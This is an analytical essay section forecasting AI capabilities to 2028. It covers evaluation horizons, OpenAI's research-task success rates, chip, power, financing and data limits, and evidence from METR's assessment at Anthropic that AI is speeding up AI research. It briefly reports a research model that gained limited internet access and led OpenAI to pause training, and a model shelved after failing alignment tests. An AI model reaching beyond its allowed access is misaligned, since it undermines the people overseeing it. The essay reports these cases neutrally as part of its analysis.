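Models have still improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably an evaluation can meet a minimum standard and still not be one METR would want to use. Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to extrapolate from, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human reviewers have to assess each result, so METR can't collect close to the 1,000 attempts it uses for a time horizon.

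One way to measure open-ended work is to choose a problem with a numerical result but no fixed solution. METR did this in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR compared what people and AI agents would have to spend for the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which they do equally well, and the agent is the better buy only below it.

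METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but many were not very original.

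At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. That is close to the time horizons of the same period, which is encouraging for people who trust the trend. With larger budgets, however, the agents' returns fell off quickly, whereas people kept finding improvements for nearly two years. Automated AI research would require agents that keep making progress on a problem after the obvious ideas run out. The rise from nothing to 1.5% across about a year of models suggests that agents may be starting to do this, but METR calls its cost figures very uncertain, and the best models of December are newer than any of the six models.

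### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has the most detailed data so far on real work. It estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks given by OpenAI's staff without further human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

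The rates differ greatly by type of work:

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from the same Russian report. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

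Code for serving models is at the bottom of this order even though it is easy to run and test, so whether a computer can check the answer doesn't fully explain where AI does best. The low position is probably due to the differences METR describes between its own tasks and real jobs. The code has to fit into a very large system that the agent didn't write, and it has to be fast as well as correct.

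In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which suggests more ability than a 46% success rate does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The announcement and the 46% figure can both be true, because if success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer, an agent can complete some week-long tasks while failing many short ones. However, an agent that fails most half-day tasks needs a lot of supervision.

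OpenAI's staff find the agents valuable anyway. In a survey of 101 people in the research organisation, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a model from 2024. By October the median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. The survey answers are hypothetical and come from the company that sells the agents, and its researchers don't pay for their use. They do show that an agent can be very useful even with a success rate that sounds low, because trying it takes the researcher little effort.

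The same staff still think they are better than the agents at deciding what to try. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers said people came up with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited all the ideas to people. One pretraining researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last.

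### Does real work lag further behind each month?

Naam argues that data of this kind show that the forecasts are badly wrong. Naam puts the 80%-success horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The software forecast in the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has risen slowly since June.

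Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published rates gives a rough check. If the two bands count as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, the results are:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown 3.8-fold over those seven months. The 50% horizon on real work grew somewhat more slowly, doubling every 5 months, which is still faster than METR's original estimate. The 80% horizon barely moved. Its values are less certain because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes, but the October figure is close to Naam's. OpenAI's agents got much better at hard tasks they used to fail, but not much more reliable on easy ones. Naam therefore seems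 to be right that the gap is growing, though how much it grows depends heavily on the reliability required.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. METR times people who are new to a project, and it estimates that an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster, which Naam accepts. If the full factor of ten applies, only about a threefold difference at OpenAI remains to be explained. Researchers may also delegate vaguer and harder jobs as agents improve, which would lower the success rate at every task length. But they may also learn which jobs suit an agent, which would raise it, and OpenAI warns that part of its reported improvement may come from changes in what people delegate. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. Giving each new model the same sample of real tasks would settle this.

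Anthropic's data is not yet useful here because the company has not released success rates in comparable detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

If the gap stays at a factor of 33, the forecast abilities will arrive only five doublings later, or 18 months at METR's fast rate. A growing gap would be a much bigger problem for the forecasts. If the 80% horizon at OpenAI grows from 16 minutes at METR's rate, it will reach about 32 hours by the end of 2028. If it keeps growing as slowly as it seems to have from March to October, it will reach about 40 minutes. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't rule out either outcome.

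Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. When a program can check the result, a lab can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that works, so 50% success is enough. When a person has to check the result closely, an agent that fails half the time may save little work. Programs can check the results of much of AI research, so AI could take over a large part of it while the 80% horizon is still short. In most other knowledge work a person has to do the checking, so the slow growth of the 80% horizon is more relevant.

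## Chips, power, money, data and deliberate limits to 2028

The trends in time horizons and benchmark scores come from years in which nearly every input to AI grew several-fold. Extending those trends to 2028 means assuming that the inputs will keep growing at about the same rate and that nobody will choose to slow down. Both assumptions look fairly safe for 2027 but are weaker for 2028, mainly because of money.

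### The supply of chips

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI also sees hints of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026, 137 million by the end of 2027 and 345 million by the end of 2028.

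The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in one year, while computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once, each using a leading model. Even the low figure is far larger than the combined research staff of every AI lab. If agents can't replace those researchers by 2028, a shortage of hardware to run them is unlikely to be the reason.

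Leading labs can also increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Starting from 20%, two companies growing at OpenAI's rate would have 47% of the total by the end of 2028. A couple of years later, they would have no more share to gain and could grow only as fast as chip production.

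### From a lab's chips to one training run

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves, times its length in seconds. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and 30% of that is a reasonable guess for a large run. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it were used to train one model for 100 days, it would do about 3.8 × 10^27 operations, or 190 times GPT-4's total.

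The fraction is uncertain. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that a Microsoft site in Atlanta can do 23 such runs a month, about 60% more than this formula gives. Lee expects another Microsoft site to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027, or nearly 700 in the roughly three months GPT-4 took to train.

No lab gives all its chips to one model, because users and experiments need most of them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users, so 60% went to research and development. Most of that 60% goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the lab never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of released models took 10% of OpenAI's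 R&D computing spending in 2024. The share was 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

The table applies these shares to a lab of OpenAI's size. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a total assumed to grow fourfold in 2026 and threefold in 2027.

| | Runs in 2027 | Runs in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at the start of the year | 6.8 million | 20 million |
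| Operations in a year, at 30% of peak speed | 6.4 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^29 |
| Left after serving users (60%) | 3.8 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^29 |
| Left for final runs (10–23% of that) | 3.8–8.8 × 10^27 | 1.1–2.6 × 10^28 |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 190–440 | 570–1,300 |

These totals could be too high, because a lab usually splits them among several models and RL gets less out of each chip than pretraining does. They could also be too low, because the lab keeps adding chips during the year and final runs keep chips busier than experiments do. Serving users may also take a larger share of the chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand. If serving users took 60% of the chips instead of 40%, every figure in the last three rows would fall by a third.

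Under the scaling law, 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would remove about two-thirds of GPT-4's loss above the floor. Better data and methods would reduce the loss further, but by how much is disputed. In 2025 Benjamin Todd projected that by about 2028 a model could have 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. A factor of roughly 1,000 comes from chips, in line with the table, and the rest assumes that methods become three times as efficient every year. Patel and Han measured a 1.9-fold yearly gain in small models. At that rate, five years of better methods would multiply effective compute by 25, for a total of only about 25,000 times GPT-4's.

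Even the top of the table's range would fall below the historical trend. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Fivefold annual growth from its release in July 2025 would reach 1.3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2028, which is more than the table leaves for all of a lab's research. Labs may not be trying to keep up that pace, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train.

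Longer training runs can't make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that on current trends the runs for leading models will reach that length around 2027. A lab that started later could use better chips and methods and overtake the longer run. Longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so fivefold growth a year would become roughly threefold without it.

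The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but in June Epoch AI expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a site in Cedar Rapids to reach more than twice Colossus 2's capacity in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion to do so in January 2028. A model that then trained at either site for three months could not come out before 2028, so these sites can help only if "by 2028" includes that year. A six-month delay, which is common in construction, would use up much of the remaining time. Labs can link several sites for one run, though so far they have shown this only at smaller scales.

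### Electricity and construction

OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. One gigawatt is enough for about a million US homes. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI plans to reach the low double digits in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. Computing power doubles faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt.

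A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, so one finished by the end of 2028 has to be started by late November 2026. Builders must therefore already have started most of the sites of this size that could affect the forecast, and local opposition probably came too late to change it much. On 3 November 2026, US voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. These votes mainly threaten capacity for 2029 and later, though some could block the expansion of a site that a lab is counting on sooner.

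In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI examined bottlenecks in power, data and computing up to 2030 and concluded that each could probably be overcome. Google DeepMind has an interest in that conclusion, but construction already under way supports it, at least up to 2028.

### Who pays

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Most of the money comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which are running out of spare cash. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that, on these trends, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

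The companies have therefore turned to outside investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder. The companies are also using large-scale leasing, according to FactSet (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread.

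One of Anthropic's deals is an example of "circular" financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt that pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee required 8.5% and are repaid last.

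Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, since Anthropic could attract nearly $50 billion of debt for a plan it announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. That is good evidence of lenders' willingness to lend in 2026, but weaker evidence about a downturn, when Broadcom would have to cover losses on Anthropic's lease just as its own chip sales fell. Chips already installed would keep running through a crisis, but lenders are funding Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages, with some $24 billion due by summer 2027. A crisis early in 2027 could therefore leave labs with much less computing power in 2028 than they plan to have.

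Todd argued in a 2025 essay that computing power and the research workforce could keep growing at recent rates until 2028, and perhaps until 2032. Beyond that, another tenfold increase in the largest training runs would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a comparable expansion of AI chips would use perhaps 40% of US electricity. Progress would slow sharply unless AI earned enough by then to pay for more growth or sped up research itself.

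Revenue has grown faster than this argument needed. Todd wrote that it was more than tripling each year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $105 billion in August 2026. Tripling each year would have given about $40 billion. The total is somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of what customers buy through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may also be slowing a little, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

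But AI revenue doesn't yet pay for the growth. The $105 billion is about a seventh of the $777 billion that Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows for 2026. Investors are covering much of the difference because they expect revenue to keep rising, so the test Todd described is still to come.

Wall Street expects the slowdown at the early end of Todd's range. In Vanguard's chart, spending rises 42% to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then only 9% to $1.2 trillion in 2028, and stays there. Computing power per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, and AI chips keep their share of the spending, sales of computing power would grow 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, instead of 2.5-fold each year. The world would then have about 240 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 instead of 345 million, a delay of roughly five months.

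So an ordinary slowdown in spending would have only a modest effect by the end of 2028. Analysts may also be underestimating spending, since between January and July 2026 they raised their forecast for 2026 from $485 billion to about $730 billion.

### Is there enough text?

A larger training run also needs more text. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, training with GPT-4's compute would work best with about 8 trillion tokens. A run of 1.1 × 10^28 operations, the low end of the table for 2028, would need 190 trillion, and a run at the high end would need nearly 300 trillion.

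Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public, human-written text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes poor text and allows for some repetition. They expected developers to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. A 2028 model could therefore just about get enough text. But a lab that overtrained a smaller model 100-fold to make it cheap to run would fall far short, because it would need ten times as much, or 1,900 trillion tokens at the low end of the table.

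Labs can repeat text, up to a point. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that reading U tokens E times is worth about as much as reading this many new tokens once:

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/15.4))]

Training on the same text four times is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much new text, so the repeated text is almost as useful as new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.6 times as much, and the limit is 16.4 times, however many passes a lab makes. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes some repetition, so a lab can't multiply it by these figures.

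Later work suggests that extra compute can stretch a fixed amount of text further. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford found that models overfit when they read the same text too many times. A penalty on large parameters 30 times stronger than usual prevented this. Combining the penalty with the averaged predictions of several separately trained models matched their baseline with about a fifth of the data. That is a good trade for labs whose chips multiply every year while the stock of text hardly grows. The experiments used only 200 million tokens, however, about a millionth of what a 2028 run would need. (Diffusion language models also cope well with repeated text.)

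Synthetic text, meaning text written by a model, works best as a supplement to ordinary text. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third web pages reworded by a model and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on reworded pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Models trained on mixtures that included textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model showed signs of "model collapse", a decline in quality that can occur when models learn from other models' output.

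The Chinese lab Moonshot AI compared repeating text with rewording it while developing its model Kimi K2 in 2025. A model trained ten times on the same passages answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly. A model trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9% correctly. Rewording seems to help a model learn the facts in a text, but it can't supply facts or skills that nobody wrote down.

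Labs can also get training data for mathematics and code from RL on checkable tasks. A shortage of text is therefore more likely to slow progress by 2028 than to stop it, and it should have the least effect on mathematics and code, which matter most for automated AI research. More text would do little to help a system pass LeCun's test, because clearing a table is a physical skill that people don't learn by reading.

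### Pauses, pacing and laws

A company or a government could also decide to slow development. AI might then miss a threshold in 2028 that transformers could have reached, and the miss would not be evidence that AI needs a new architecture.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its RL, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they had stopped all progress, they would have shortened a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months by about 15%, which is well within METR's measurement error.

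The lasting changes may cause longer delays. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes training models without live internet access and reviewing them at each step from research to staff use to release. It says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief as saying the model fell short in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the public waited perhaps a month longer for a new model.

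A model keeps its abilities even if the lab cancels its release. A lab could automate AI research with a model it never sells, and outsiders who judge by public models would conclude that it hadn't. A fair test of whether a model can do most knowledge work, however, requires giving outsiders access.

Agreed limits could cause much longer delays. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity. If labs agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that limit in about five months at its 2026 rate. If the safeguards then took a year, that wait would use up about half the time between now and the end of 2028.

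A limit on loss alone might not limit capability, though, since OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, offered to collaborate but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more RL.

Congress is unlikely to act in time to affect the forecast. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would each let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further, letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if it became law today, they would not apply until June 2028. If it passed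 after the middle of 2027, they would start too late to matter under either meaning of "by 2028". President Trump said in November that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation". A serious accident could change that, but the labs could respond to one much faster, as OpenAI did in September.

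## AI that speeds up AI research

Chips, power and money take years to arrange. Research labour could grow much faster, because a lab with enough chips can start thousands of copies of a model at once, and each new model can do more of the research than the last. If each model shortens the time needed to build the next, progress could speed up even while computing power grows at a steady rate.

People call this recursive self-improvement, but they don't agree on what the term means. Two METR researchers (2026), who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found three uses. Some people apply it to any case where a model's abilities help build better models. Others apply it only when that feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI improves itself with no people involved. The two researchers avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback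 is, which is also what matters for a forecast to 2028.

### Why speeding up part of the work isn't enough

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work on a new model s times faster and leaves the rest alone. Work that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 53% of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.47 + 0.053 = 0.523 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.9. Even if AI did its 53% instantly, the remaining 47% would limit the speed-up to 1/0.47, or 2.1.

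| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI does some research tasks quickly, a lab gains far more from extending it to new tasks than from making it faster. The formula assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work, though. If they shift towards the tasks AI has sped up, for example by testing more ideas in code, they can gain somewhat more than the formula predicts.

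It is hard to tell from a speedup in coding how much AI research as a whole has sped up. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that several standard economic models all implied researchers had become more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post suggested instead that people now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. If so, much of the extra code is worth less than the old code, and Kwa's main assumption is wrong.

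Researchers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them aren't conclusive either. In a trial by METR (2025), experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. When METR ran a new version of the trial, so many developers refused to work without AI that the results were unreliable. METR (2026) still thinks AI was probably helping more by then.

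### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop as a whole comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of progress in pretraining and RL, training compute, spending on agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

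METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment, based partly on evidence it could not publish, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks.

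Anthropic had not released three of the models behind the estimate. It finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. The absence of the unreleased models may partly explain why the public ECI showed no matching acceleration in 2026.

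METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says they can't explain why it has lasted. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR calls this figure uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

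The scores started to climb faster around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with AI speeding up AI research. One researcher told METR of promising directions found "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. But Anthropic has not yet automated AI research. METR found that Claude mostly assists researchers and can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

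Staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a pace that only doubled. By the formula, a twelvefold gain on about half the work would be enough to double the pace. Staff may have been thinking only of the tasks Claude helps with, or they may have been too optimistic. Or 12 times as much research may bring much less than 12 times as much progress.

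METR also looked for bottlenecks in training compute, compute for experiments, data and the supply of better algorithms. It saw no convincing sign that any of them would stop progress in the 12 months after its assessment, but its view changed several times as it received more detail, so it isn't confident. Those 12 months cover most of the time until the start of 2028, but less than half of the time until the end of 2028.

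### How much readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a road map" for going faster.

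METR could still publish its conclusions freely and describe what was missing. It acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, that its own team disagreed, and that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Outsiders can partly check the 1.9 measurement against public models, but they can't check the 80%, which is an expert opinion.

The measured speed-up can also be interpreted differently. Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-time jump. Allowing for that jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers that METR relied mainly on the evidence that Anthropic removed. That is a fair reply, but outsiders can't assess it. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of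 its own older ones. METR says this could mean that Anthropic started from an unusually slow pace and was catching up. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, looked for a flaw in METR's result using public data and ended up convinced the result was right.

Anthropic has since accepted the main finding. In August its public risk report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one. The company had a reason to exaggerate, because fast progress appeals to investors. But it also had a reason to deny crossing the threshold, because it had promised to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then.

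The trends in measured ability already include some of the speed-up from AI. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months reflects recent models, which AI helped to build, so dividing it by 1.9 would count that help twice. A forecast should go beyond the existing trend only if it assumes that AI will speed up research more than it already does.

### OpenAI's account, and 2027

Pachocki attributes only a smaller part of the 2026 fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to AI automation. This doesn't contradict METR, because the benchmark scores it used also reflect RL and everything else that happens after pretraining. OpenAI may also have had a backlog of research to work through. But the difference is a good reason not to apply METR's 80% to the whole industry.

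OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year when the one with a loss of about 0.76 suddenly began to produce important results. In OpenAI's post on perplexity, Pachocki argues that deep learning research could change just as suddenly, since people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. He therefore thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable "as soon as 2027".

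"Conceivable" is much weaker than "likely", and Pachocki concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A computer can check a finished proof without training anything, but a lab eventually has to train a large model to find out whether a new pretraining method works in one, because a method that helps small models may not help large ones. If many new ideas arrived in 2027, testing them could still take much of 2028.

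Other people at the labs expect full automation a little later. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimates an over 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Both dates count as "by 2028" only if that phrase includes all of 2028.

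### Why the loop might stay weak

Forethought treats the chips needed for experiments and the time needed for training as the two main obstacles to a runaway loop in which software improves without extra hardware. Suppose each new generation of models takes six months, half for research and half for the final training run. If AI made the research ten times faster, a generation would take 3.3 months. Even if research were instant, training would still take three months, so the pace could at most double. Forethought responds that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs need less computation, which raises that limit over time. Labs will also have several times as many chips by 2028, although the larger models they want to train will use up some of the gain.

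Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Say each generation speeds up research by a factor g, while the work needed for the next generation grows by a factor d. Each generation then takes d/g times as long as the one before. Starting from six months:

| g | d | Length of successive generations, in months | Generations finished in 25 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5, 2.9, 2.4 | 6 |
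| 1.25 | 1.25 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 6, 7.2, 8.6 | 3 |

AI does a growing share of the research in every row, but progress speeds up only in the first. Taken literally, that row would fit infinitely many generations into three years, so something else, such as the length of a training run, would have to limit progress first. Nobody knows g or d. The METR researchers call the link between a model's ability and the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their calculation. A speed-up that has lasted a year at Anthropic suggests that d has not exceeded g so far, but a year covers only a few generations.

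Research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, is improving more slowly than coding. In one of Anthropic's tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Choosing a research direction has no such clear score. OpenAI's researchers still credited most of the core ideas in their recent models to people. If such choices make up a tenth of the work and get no faster, research can speed up at most tenfold, which is still a lot. Poor taste matters more if it wastes scarce computing power on bad experiments.

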